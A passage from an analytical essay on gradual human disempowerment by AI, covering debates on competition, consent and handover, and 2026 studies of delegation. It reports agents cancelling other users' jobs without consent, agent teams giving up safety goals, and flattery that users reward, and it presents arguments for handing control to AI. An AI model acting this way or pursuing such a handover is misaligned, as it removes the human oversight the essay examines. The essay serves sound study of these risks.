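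Kulveit replied that this view is too economic. Economists usually treat what consumers want as given, but he thinks culture largely creates it, so whoever produces most of the culture greatly influences demand. He gave the example of people in India and Pakistan who run anonymous right-wing accounts on American Twitter for the small payments. He said these people influence what Elon Musk thinks, even though they have almost no economic power and Musk is more than ten million times richer.

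Davidson answered that ideas that are really bad for Musk tend to reduce his influence, and that humans would own the AI systems producing the culture. Human ownership offers little reassurance, because humans also own today's clickbait farms, which benefit their owners by making what everyone else reads worse. An AI that produces clickbait for a company doesn't have to be misaligned, and competition between such companies could make public debate steadily worse.

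Still, a worse debate might not persuade people to give up their property. A commenter suggested that even if pro-AI groups paid for 99 percent of all new material, the other 1 percent might be enough for human-friendly writers and film-makers. People's attention is limited, and once AI makes excellent work cheap, a small budget could produce something just as engaging. The commenter said the court of Louis XVI put up with Voltaire's hostile opinions because no equally witty writer was flattering the aristocracy, whereas AI could give each side as many witty writers as it wanted.

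One of the paper's authors complained that Davidson had looked at the economy, culture and the state separately, when the danger is that trouble in each makes the others worse. For example, the idea that people should hand over power as fast as possible could spread while they are still rich. Davidson made a good point in reply, asking why the three areas wouldn't keep each other healthy, since they all serve people tolerably well today. Feedback makes a trend stronger but doesn't determine its direction. The authors expect a bad direction because wages disappear first, which removes one of the supports. If human owners kept their income and used it to defend culture and the state, the same feedback could work in their favour.

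### Presidents, chief executives and their advisers

Davidson finds it hardest to imagine the most powerful people losing control. He estimates that a few dozen people control the few countries and companies that lead in AI. If alignment were solved, these people could have truthful, superintelligent assistants to warn them that their current course leads to catastrophe. They would have strong reason to listen, and they would be few enough to negotiate with one another.

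He thinks they would very probably be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two governments decide each year whether to keep human commanders in charge of their armed forces. If both keep them, each government gets a benefit of 3. If both remove them, each gets 1. If only one removes them, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single year, removing the commanders is the better choice whatever the other government does. But if the rival responds by removing its own for good, the first government gets 2 more that year and 2 less in every later year than if both had kept them. Keeping the commanders therefore gives a higher expected total as long as each year is more likely than not to be followed by another.

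This works only if each side can see what the other has done and is still able to respond. If one year's advantage were enough to win a war, the losing side would have no chance to respond later. Davidson himself notes that one country's AI may have to inspect the code and training data of another's to confirm that it will keep a promise, and the other country may refuse because it fears spying. One of the paper's authors added that rivals who want a deal can still fail to agree on how to divide the gains.

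Davidson suggests that, as a last resort, leaders could have themselves uploaded or retreat to a bunker during fierce competition, then take control of what their AI delegates had won. This follows from Carlsmith's distinction, though it sounds far-fetched, because delegates can work on a leader's behalf even if she does none of the work herself. It also requires the delegates to remain bound by their promise for as long as the competition lasts.

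Kulveit's main reply was that Davidson misunderstands who is in charge. He thinks the head of a state or a large company often serves the institution more than they control it, and he asked whom a government's AI would be aligned to. If it is aligned to the American government as an institution, officials may end up rubber-stamping its decisions. If it is aligned to the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship, and he expects both the state and its citizens to fight that. Davidson wondered why officials would let themselves be reduced to rubber-stamping when they could see it coming and adjust the AI's goals. He also wondered why an AI that served the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal purposes, such as protecting its people.

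Good advice doesn't help if nobody asks for it. Political leaders already choose bad advisers and ignore good ones, a pattern Steve Byrnes calls the conservation of wisdom. In one of Byrnes's examples, Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls, but he imposed them anyway. Byrnes doubts that access to AI would have changed that. A leader who prefers comfortable answers may pick an assistant that gives them.

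Other people may ask and get no useful answer. In a separate online exchange about the paper, Kulveit imagined an honest assistant that tells its user that humanity is gradually losing power and that only a massive reform of government would prevent it. The assistant then apologises that it can't advise on how to achieve this reform, because doing so would be illegal and government-aligned systems are monitoring it, and offers mental health tips. Duvenaud expects something similar in practice. He told Wiblin that states are unlikely to let citizens have AI that could organise a coup or even an effective protest, and will keep the most capable models for themselves.

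These replies are more convincing about ordinary citizens than about the people Davidson has in mind. A government might restrict the assistants its citizens use, but its leaders would be unlikely to accept the same limits for themselves. If only the leaders get honest advice, they will most likely keep their power while everyone else loses it.

One of the paper's authors suggested that leaders might knowingly take a bad deal in which they are rich and powerful for a hundred years and then let their AI do as it pleases with their domain. If enough leaders accepted, the others would have to follow to stay competitive. Davidson asked why a leader wouldn't hand over to an AI that shared her interests instead. The author insisted that this could happen without misalignment, because people can face hard trade-offs between the near and distant future. But he then said his "true objection" was a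 high alignment tax, which would keep people from using safe AI. That is a serious worry, but it doesn't explain how leaders would lose control if loyal AI were as cheap and capable as any other.

### Competition can reward cooperation

Both sides so far have assumed that competition is the danger and argued over whether people can restrain it. Beren Millidge questioned that assumption in a keynote at the Post-AGI Workshop in San Diego in December 2025. He said that plankton compete about as fiercely as anything alive, yet no single species has taken over the ocean. Under what biologists call frequency-dependent selection, when a species becomes very common, others do well by specialising against it, and its advantage shrinks. This suggests that a single ruthless type of company might not take over the freight market, because the more common it became, the more its rivals would gain by learning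 to beat it.

Millidge makes a similar argument about values. He says people acquired kindness, friendship and a sense of fairness because groups whose members cooperated beat individuals who didn't, not because life was easy. Anger at cheats helped keep cooperation going. AI systems might cooperate even better, because they could share thoughts directly, remember every broken promise and inspect one another's workings for signs of deceit. If countries allowed such inspection, it would remove the obstacle to treaties that Davidson describes.

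Millidge says, however, that cooperation needs many parties of roughly equal power, gains from trade, a way to catch cheats, and repeated dealings between parties who remember each other. An AI powerful enough to ignore everyone else has no need to cooperate. If AI systems can merge, they might form one enormous mind, and he has no firm view of what its values would be.

The most important of several listeners' objections below the transcript is that the cooperation might not include humans. One commenter compared AI systems to corporations, which have reputations and keep agreements, and said a world containing only corporations would be dead. Another expected the interesting cooperation to begin after people had lost. Millidge seems to partly agree, since he wants brain-computer interfaces to bring humans into the AI systems' society.

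In the competition route, the AI systems are loyal, so each cooperates on its operator's behalf. A treaty between two companies' AI systems would be a treaty between their shareholders. Millidge's conditions could hold among the AI systems even though no human could meet them unaided. People who own no capable AI would have no one to negotiate for them.

### Would there be time to respond?

Davidson argues that a gradual problem is easier to fix than a sudden one. By the time an AI takeover or a coup is obvious, powerful opponents may already be blocking any response. A slow loss of control would give people years to study it with far better tools than they have now, which he thinks is a reason to leave much of the work until later.

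The leak example gives him some support. At 2 percent a year, people would still hold about 90 percent of everything after five years and more than half after thirty. For decades they would easily be strong enough to change the law. But they would have to notice the loss, and they may not learn much from the register of shareholders. Every share could still have a human name next to it long after the owners could no longer influence the company, as with the king and his customs officers. Duvenaud mentions a project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index, meant to track how much agency people are losing.

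He is less hopeful about what would happen once people did notice. If 30 or 40 percent of the population had no work and plenty of time to protest, he told Wiblin, governments could no longer tolerate protest as they do today. They would also have less reason to let people move about freely, because they would no longer need them to go to work. He expects every candidate to promise to keep humans in charge, but he expects competition with other countries to stop the winners from doing it.

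This is a plausible account of how democracies might become less free, but only citizens lose control in it. The ministers ordering the crackdown would still be in charge. Davidson's argument about time is therefore strongest for a small elite and weakest for the majority, who would have to act while governments still depend on them. That period could be much shorter than the decades in the leak example.

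### Davidson's case against himself

Davidson also tried to build the most convincing version of gradual disempowerment he could, and found it stronger than he had expected. In his first attempt, about 20 leading AI companies and several geopolitical blocs compete, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt the models for customers. The AI doesn't seek power, but it isn't fully aligned. People have to use it to keep up, even though it gives them only a little of what they want and diverts more than 99 percent of the resources to worthless projects of its own. They adopt ideologies that excuse this because they don't want to think they are selling out humanity for a higher salary. The scenario is disturbing, but it depends heavily on the AI being misaligned.

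He then asked whether the story could still hold if alignment were solved. In this version, companies could build truthful AI but choose not to, because customers prefer an assistant that flatters them and their political side. Governments prefer one that makes their rivalries sound noble. Companies that sell flattery don't want to admit it internally, and eventually even their owners and staff have no truthful system to consult, so nobody is warned when catastrophe approaches.

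In this version, the AI does what the company that deployed it intends, so the case belongs to the competition route even though the AI serves its users badly. This version also provides the missing cause of a leak, since people who have heard for years that ownerless AI companies are harmless, or even admirable, might choose to give them property and legal rights.

Some people would still insist on the truth, and they could keep their wealth by copying their rivals' strategies. Davidson supposes they might own less than 1 percent of the total. They could keep that share forever and still see almost everything else go to waste. If a vote decided what to do with the resources of space, they would lose, because strategy-stealing would not give them a majority.

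He doesn't think the danger is large. AI has to be truthful wherever customers can check its answers, and he expects this truthfulness to carry over to questions they can't check. Employees would have strong reasons to want honest models and could run them inside the company. Flattery might sell well, but he doubts that honesty would sell so badly that nobody could even warn people. Wealthy people do sometimes surround themselves with flatterers, but they also tend to hire good accountants to tell them the truth about their money. This danger would require that hardly anyone with power wanted an honest answer about their own future, and that this lasted for decades.

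## Would it be a catastrophe if people chose every step?

Suppose Davidson's objections fail, and people in the freight world permanently lose control of companies and governments whose AI has obeyed every order. Carlsmith's sixth premise covers only misaligned AI, so we need a separate argument to show that this loss of control would be an existential catastrophe.

### Ord's definition

Carlsmith starts from Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's "humanity" includes any new moral agents people give rise to, which could include AI systems. The definition therefore doesn't require humans to stay in charge, and a future in which AI makes every decision could in principle fulfil humanity's potential.

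Extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation would destroy that potential. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) adds the unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. If the freight world is a catastrophe, it is probably of this kind.

The answer depends largely on what "potential" means. If it means the value of the best future still possible, the freight world has lost none of its potential, because everyone could still agree to bring the reviewers back. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, rejects this reading with the example of a global dictatorship that people have about a 1 percent chance of overthrowing. The best future remains possible, but the dictatorship's arrival still seems catastrophic.

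Potential could also mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Greaves objects that a lasting dictatorship is bad precisely because we don't expect people to act that well. Competition is bad for the same reason, since the freight firms could all stop racing but won't.

She prefers to ask how far an event lowers the *expected* value of the future, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose a future in which people regain control is worth 100 and one in which they don't is worth 2. With a 1 percent chance of recovery, the expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or about 3. Carlsmith's own wording, about the paths civilisation could *realistically* take, suggests a similar approach. He notes that, awkwardly, merely learning the universe is smaller than we thought could count as a catastrophe if we use expected value.

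### Individual consent and collective choice

When Carlsmith discusses premise 6, he describes the disempowerment as permanent and *unintentional*. He allows that sharing power with AI, especially conscious and cooperative AI, may be the right path if people choose it "on purpose, with full knowledge". He wants people to keep control until they are mature enough to choose wisely.

The freight world is hard to judge by this standard, because each manager dropped review on purpose. Suppose two firms share a yearly profit of 100. They get 50 each if they follow the same policy, but if only one drops review, it gets 75 and the other gets 25. Each owner also values staying in charge of the firm, and after paying the reviewers this is worth 10 a year to her. Her total is then:

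| | Rival keeps review | Rival drops review |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps review | 60 | 35 |
| She drops review | 75 | 50 |

Dropping review makes her 15 better off whatever her rival does. The same is true for her rival, so both drop it and end up with 50 instead of 60. Nobody deceived or threatened them, and each would honestly say she chose her policy. But both would vote for a law that made them keep their reviewers. Each owner consented to her own decision, given what the other was doing, but neither had the chance to choose whether they both kept review or both dropped it.

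If both owners preferred the world without review, one could fairly call it their joint choice, but everyone else it affects would still have had no say.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* uses the term "evolutionary future" for one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Assadi's historical example is farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their populations grew and they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

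Assadi counts an outcome as chosen if the dominant parties could have settled on it in a bargain, even if it leaves none of them fully satisfied. Competition can also be part of a chosen future if someone set it up for a purpose. A defender of the freight world might therefore say that voters chose a free market in freight and have to accept the results. This is reasonable for the early years, but people who vote for cheap deliveries haven't agreed to lose their influence over the government forever.

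Suppose instead that an informed public endorses a handover. A country runs an AI ministry alongside its human one for ten years and publishes the results. A treaty ensures that the country won't lose trade if it keeps its human officials. After a long public debate about what they would be giving up, the voters decide to close the human ministry. Humans no longer make the decisions, just as in the freight world, but the voters knew what they were choosing and could have refused without becoming poorer.

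Assadi very much doubts that anyone, including these voters, can know enough about the long-run effects of such decisions. A permanent handover would also bind people who aren't born yet and can't consent. If the public can reverse its decision, it has less need for perfect foresight, and later generations can vote again.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be rich and comfortable but no longer steer the economy, culture or the state. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy.

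Suppose a household earns 100 a year and spends 40 of it on food, housing and energy. Decades later its income is 500, but the whole economy has grown a thousandfold. If the necessities now cost 200, the household lives much better than before, but its disempowerment is relative because its share of the economy has shrunk to one two-hundredth of what it was. If instead AI-run firms have bid up the price of land and energy until the same necessities cost 600, the household can't afford them, and its disempowerment is absolute.

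Relative disempowerment could look like success in other areas too. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and even what the existing law is. The paper's cultural example is Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whom produce more elaborate art and share it more widely than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in their countries.

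Absolute disempowerment could happen if suppliers stopped producing what people need because other customers paid more. People might also live under laws too complex for them to understand, in a state that treated their involvement as a security risk. Kulveit and colleagues compare people in this position to cattle on an industrial farm, which depend on systems they neither understand nor influence.

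The second outcome would clearly be a catastrophe. But Kulveit and colleagues call even relative disempowerment "an enormous loss of human potential", because people could no longer direct resources towards their own ends. They are comparing the outcome with what people could have had, not with life today. The household is five times richer than before, but if it had kept its share of the economy, its income would be 100,000 instead of 500. It has missed out on 99.5 percent of that income.

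This comparison shows a drastic loss of *value* only if the rest of the economy does little good. Kulveit and colleagues imagine the rest going to vast computing facilities that run calculations for purposes irrelevant to people. Greaves points out that replacing humans needn't be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if their successors are also intelligent and sentient. Even AI that felt nothing might create large numbers of other beings with good lives. If most of the thousandfold economy supported beings like these, the household's small share would matter much less.

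Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes *power over* someone, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise wouldn't, from *power to*, the capacity to do a broad range of things. Bales is most interested in the capacity to build a flourishing life. In relative disempowerment, people mostly keep this capacity in their private lives, since they can still travel, study and raise children. They lose their power over institutions, because customers can't make a company change course and voters can't make a ministry do so. As a group, they also lose the power to decide what kind of society they live in. In absolute disempowerment, people lose the power to build a decent private life as well.

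Being under someone's power isn't always disempowering. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The players have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers. Bales uses "domination" only for illegitimate power, and thinks legitimacy plausibly depends in part on whether whoever holds the power has to respond to the interests of the people under it. An AI ministry that voters had approved and could close would be much like the coach. If voters could no longer influence the ministry, it might still treat them just as well, but only while its instructions happened to suit them.

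Bales mostly leaves open how bad disempowerment is and whether some of it might be desirable. He says it matters who loses control, since a cruel dictator losing power is different from a democracy losing it.

### The case for a handover

Davidson thinks Kulveit and colleagues are too quick to assume that handing decisions to AI is bad. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and argues that well-aligned AI could do better on every count. He says refusing to hand over control to such AI could be "a grave mistake", and compares keeping humans in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. He cares whether the decisions are good for people, or are what people would have wanted, not who makes them. A handover might even increase people's effective control, because capable AI could achieve what human officials had promised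 for years without success.

The comparison with a child only partly supports Davidson. Parents make decisions for a ten-year-old, but they are also preparing the child to take over. A handover to AI might never end, and people would get worse at making decisions the longer it lasted. His argument is still a strong reply to anyone who thinks human control is valuable regardless of what people do with it. If human officials would cause a famine that an AI ministry would prevent, keeping the officials in charge would harm other people.

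The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) goes further in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, arguing that in the best future AI would make most of the important decisions, because it could be more virtuous, more intelligent and faster than people. Human societies have made terrible moral errors throughout history, and ours is probably making some too. Most future minds may be digital, and humans might neglect them as they have neglected other outsiders. The essay compares a handover to electing representatives, and suggests a compromise in which humans keep the solar system while AI decides how to use the rest of the universe. That would be an extreme case of relative disempowerment, but people might be happy to choose it.

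Bentham's Bulldog guesses that if nobody guides the future by moral reasoning, it will have less than 1 percent of the value of the best possible future, and expects this to happen if humans stay in charge. If that is right, permanent human control would come close to an existential catastrophe. But the guess depends on the best futures being enormously better than merely good ones, and on people not listening to good moral advice. There is also little evidence that AI would do better. Bentham's Bulldog observes that today's models are friendlier and more reflective than people, but pleasant conversation is weak evidence of how a system would govern.

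Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want the kind of handover seen in the freight world, and warns against letting profit-maximising AI without moral aims end up with most of the world's resources. On this view, people should have strong evidence before a handover that the AI is aligned, good at moral philosophy, consistent in what it wants and open to changing its values for good reasons. It should also have proved itself on smaller tasks, such as running a company.

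The essay admits that these conditions may be hard to enforce if the handover is gradual and nobody is in charge of it. But it argues that some clear decisions would still have to come up, such as whether to give AI control of the legal system. By then, though, competition may have left a government with nobody who could test the AI's decisions or run the courts without it. Such a government would be unable to dismiss the AI the way voters can dismiss a disappointing representative, because voters can manage without that person.

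### When losing control becomes a catastrophe

If people in the freight world regained control after forty years, they would have lived through a bad period but not an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense. Greaves notes that a definition based on expected value can still count a temporary disaster as an existential catastrophe. In her example, a sadist creates so many tortured people in one century that the harm outweighs everything good that follows, even though life returns to normal. She suggests requiring permanence to exclude such cases. Nobody in year 40 could be certain that the loss of control was permanent, but competition gives some reason to expect it to last, since any country that brought back human officials would fall behind the others.

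A permanent loss of control might still turn out well. Nobody chose the change to farming, yet thousands of years later most people live longer and are much richer than their ancestors. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would be good or bad, but argues that being good and being competitive overlap only partly. If the best possible futures are much better than ordinary good ones, competition could produce a pleasant world that still falls far short of the best.

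Consent doesn't rule out a catastrophe either. According to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord divides unrecoverable dystopias into those that none of the people living in them want (undesired), those that some want (enforced) and those that most want (desired). A well-informed public could vote for a handover, remain satisfied with it, and still have given up nearly everything of value. In the two-firm example, if both owners and everyone else wish the firms had kept their reviewers, the result is closer to an undesired dystopia, provided that it is also permanent and bad enough.

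Whether a lack of informed consent could by itself make an AI takeover a catastrophe depends on how much self-government is worth. Suppose AI runs the world forever and makes excellent decisions, but nobody ever agreed to it. If self-government makes up 5 percent of the value of people's future, losing it is a real loss but not a drastic one. If it makes up most of the value, even a well-run world would be a catastrophe. Someone who accepts the lower figure still has a practical reason to care about consent, because people who can refuse a handover can also stop one that is going badly.

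## Is competition already wearing down human oversight, and what pushes back?

People can stop a bad handover to AI only if they notice it in time, and since 2025 researchers have begun to measure parts of the process. They have good figures on how much work people delegate to AI. They know much less about how far competition drives that delegation, and almost nothing about whether people could take the work back.

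### Delegation inside an AI company

OpenAI tracks how much of its own research its AI agents do. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October agents working on their own completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, their success rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

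Part of the rise may come from researchers' choice of tasks rather than from better agents, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Suppose agents always succeed at 70 percent of easy tasks and 10 percent of hard ones. If easy tasks go from 22 to 60 percent of what researchers hand over, overall success rises from 23 to 46 percent even though the agents haven't improved. This caveat matters less for oversight than for measuring AI's abilities, because people who learn what agents do well and hand over more of it are still delegating more.

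They are also delegating more than they could carefully read. Infobae reports that each researcher was running 5.7 workdays of agent effort per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking this work would have 84 minutes for each agent workday. Yet TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. These figures support the step in which human review becomes the slow and expensive part of a process.

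The figures don't show that OpenAI has dropped review. The researchers who work on pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, credited people with all the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. The figures also don't isolate the effect of competition. OpenAI has strong rivals, but its researchers might delegate just as much without them, because agents save time.

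### More supervision and a smaller share for pay

Evidence from a wider range of employers is more reassuring. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), a working group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied more than 20 companies in four industry groups. In the uses of AI it examined, workers supervised automated systems more and ran processes by hand less. The group found no consistent pattern in how required skills had changed.

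Human supervision was therefore growing at these companies, at least on paper. They could still dismiss their reviewers later, as the freight company did. A list of duties is also weak evidence of how well people perform them. Someone who approves a hundred requests a day without reading them still counts as a supervisor, and research on approval fatigue gives reason to expect that some supervisors do this.

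Workers' share of income bears on a later step, in which people lose influence because the economy no longer needs their work. In the third quarter of 2026, employees' pay and benefits fell to 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income the economy generates. Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn't—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy* reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half. Corporate profits reached a record 13.2 percent of the total, up from an average of 9 percent in the year before the pandemic.

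The competition route can't explain most of the decline in workers' share of America's income, because most of it happened before AI could have caused it. The share peaked at about 58 percent in 1970. Economists blame cheaper computing, globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of a few very productive companies. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, reports that the economist Gregory Daco thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI. If the share kept falling at its average pace since 1970, it would still be about 43 percent in 2070. But it has fallen faster in the past several years, and AI may speed up the decline further.

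Labour's share of income also depends on how it is defined. CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* puts it at its lowest in almost 80 years, a different record from the one that goes back to 1929. Kulveit and colleagues give a share of 60 percent, but they use another measure, so the difference between that figure and 49.6 percent isn't a ten-point fall. On any definition, the share measures income, not control, and the income workers lose may go to other people, such as shareholders.

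### Loyal agents can produce bad results together

The competition route also requires that AI systems can leave their operators worse off as a group even when each system serves its own operator well. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested something close to this by putting AI agents in four simulated settings where several users needed the same limited resource. Researchers' agents shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Programmers' agents tried to get fixes into shared software before a deadline. Patients' agents competed for urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and personal assistant agents arranged one food order or trip for a group.

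The experiment compared a team of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everyone. The agents in the team could message each other. There were 77 scenarios, most of them run 20 times for each arrangement. The table shows results for two Claude models. For the computing budget and the software deadline, the figures are percentages of the best achievable outcome. For the clinic, they show how often the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who made way got a new one.

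| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the group bookings, the shared agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did.

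The result supports the general idea that agents loyal to their users can still produce bad outcomes together, but much of the trouble came from clumsiness rather than rivalry. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from 4 to 16 agents, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents making group bookings often paid before reading their messages. In more than half of the Claude teams' runs, these agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support, which their users are unlikely to have intended.

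Better instructions fixed some of this. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 team from 70.5 to 95.3 percent, well above the shared agent. For the computing budget, an extra agent that directed the others helped at every team size. Rival freight firms would find it harder to use a directing agent, because none would want to take orders from another's agent, and competition law might forbid it. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that a directing agent isn't always available in systems that arise on their own.

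One finding comes closer to showing selection. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so if people chose agents by results, they might come to prefer the ones that interfere. However, the score measures what the whole group achieved, so it doesn't show that the interfering agent's own user gained.

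Delegating decisions to AI can also be a disadvantage. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 GPT agents choose a route, then added a sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip. The agents crowded onto one road and avoided a nearly empty one, and the average journey time rose from 64 to 95 minutes. In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents averaged 80 minutes and the people 44, because people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. Competition in that setting would reward people who kept making their own decisions. Their advantage came from the agents all thinking alike, so it might shrink if users had more varied AI.

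### Who looks after the whole?

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient.

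No program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. If a program treats *n* patients, the average cost is

(4,000n + 500(100 − n)) / 100 = 500 + 35n

The budget covers treatment for at most 14 patients, so even a perfect program that stayed within it would miss half the cases. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents gave up.

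Teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the catch rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, and about 1 and 5 points with two weaker models. On a second task, a program that recommends news articles, Mythos Preview instead had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or assume that a more capable model will behave better in a team.

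On the sepsis task, Srinivasan and colleagues trace most of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it was missing patients, or try to fix it. Single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams across the five models, and 4 points higher after the researchers controlled for these three behaviours. For the news recommender, this explanation held consistently for only one model.

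This experiment fits the competition route unusually well in one respect, because the agents mostly stayed within the tasks the manager had given them and nobody looked after the result as a whole. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a safety document for the team. It involved no people, and in most cases it brought teams close to single-agent behaviour. A company could fix its safety problem this way and still have no employee who understood the program.

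Neither study includes firms competing for customers. Paliskara and colleagues cite earlier work in which simulated companies staffed by teams of agents were more effective but less aligned than single agents. If buyers notice effectiveness sooner than they notice a missing safeguard, such teams could spread. This selection step is so far an inference from separate experiments.

### What users reward

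Competition can also act through what people like. *Who's in Charge?* used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 by whether they might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over personal decisions. The most common severe risk was distorted beliefs, found in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Including moderate cases of any kind, the rate was about 8 percent for conversations on relationships and lifestyle and below 1 percent for software development.

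Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential of this kind. A company that trains its AI to win approval could therefore be rewarding the behaviour, and a rival that refused to do so might have less satisfied customers. This somewhat supports Davidson's story about companies that sell flattery. Such conversations also appeared to become more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of people who leave feedback may have changed.

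The study provides little evidence about businesses like the freight company. Its first step screened out purely technical uses of AI, so a manager who stopped checking delivery plans would probably not appear in the results. It also measures effects on one person in one conversation, and it distinguishes these from the more permanent loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

### Four cases of restraint

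Companies and governments have also held back. Restraint may put them at little disadvantage, in which case selection against it is weak. Or the disadvantage may be large, and something has led them to accept it so far.

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release the following month. The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so the delay was short. Customers don't want an AI that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so safety was partly in OpenAI's commercial interest. This case suggests that competition selects fairly weakly against alignment testing. It provides hardly any evidence about whether competition selects against human review, because the AI in the competition route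 would pass every alignment test.

OpenAI's other responses have the same limit, in that the company became more careful about faulty AI while handing more work to AI in general. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which agents working on a security task caused serious harm, the company paused some of its training work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI reports that the working time its researchers devoted to safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September. But the median researcher's daily use of agents grew by 62 percent between September and October alone.

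*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has asked for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and for mandatory safety rules. Asking for rules that bind every company is some evidence that the chief scientist thinks a company would put itself at a disadvantage by slowing down alone.

The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the new one still kept more than four fifths of the improvement. Few ordinary customers pay for skill at cyberattacks, so Moonshot gave up little commercially. A company that gave up a tenth of its speed to keep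 human reviewers would be a much better test of whether competition wears down human oversight.

California's action against driverless cars more clearly cost a company business. In November the state barred Waymo's cars from its freeways after several entered a construction closure. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept running on city streets, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. So far, the regulator has withstood commercial pressure. It helped that the failure was easy to see and that plenty of people could still drive. Waymo calculates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and the state may find the ban harder to defend if that record holds.

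Britain's effort is the only one of the four aimed at human control itself. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). He wants to pursue an agreement when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. This is still a proposal, so we can't conclude from it that selection is weak. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham would put international principles ahead of a British law. A government afraid of falling behind its neighbours would make the same choice, though there are other good reasons to want a common standard.

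### Jedlička's missing feedback

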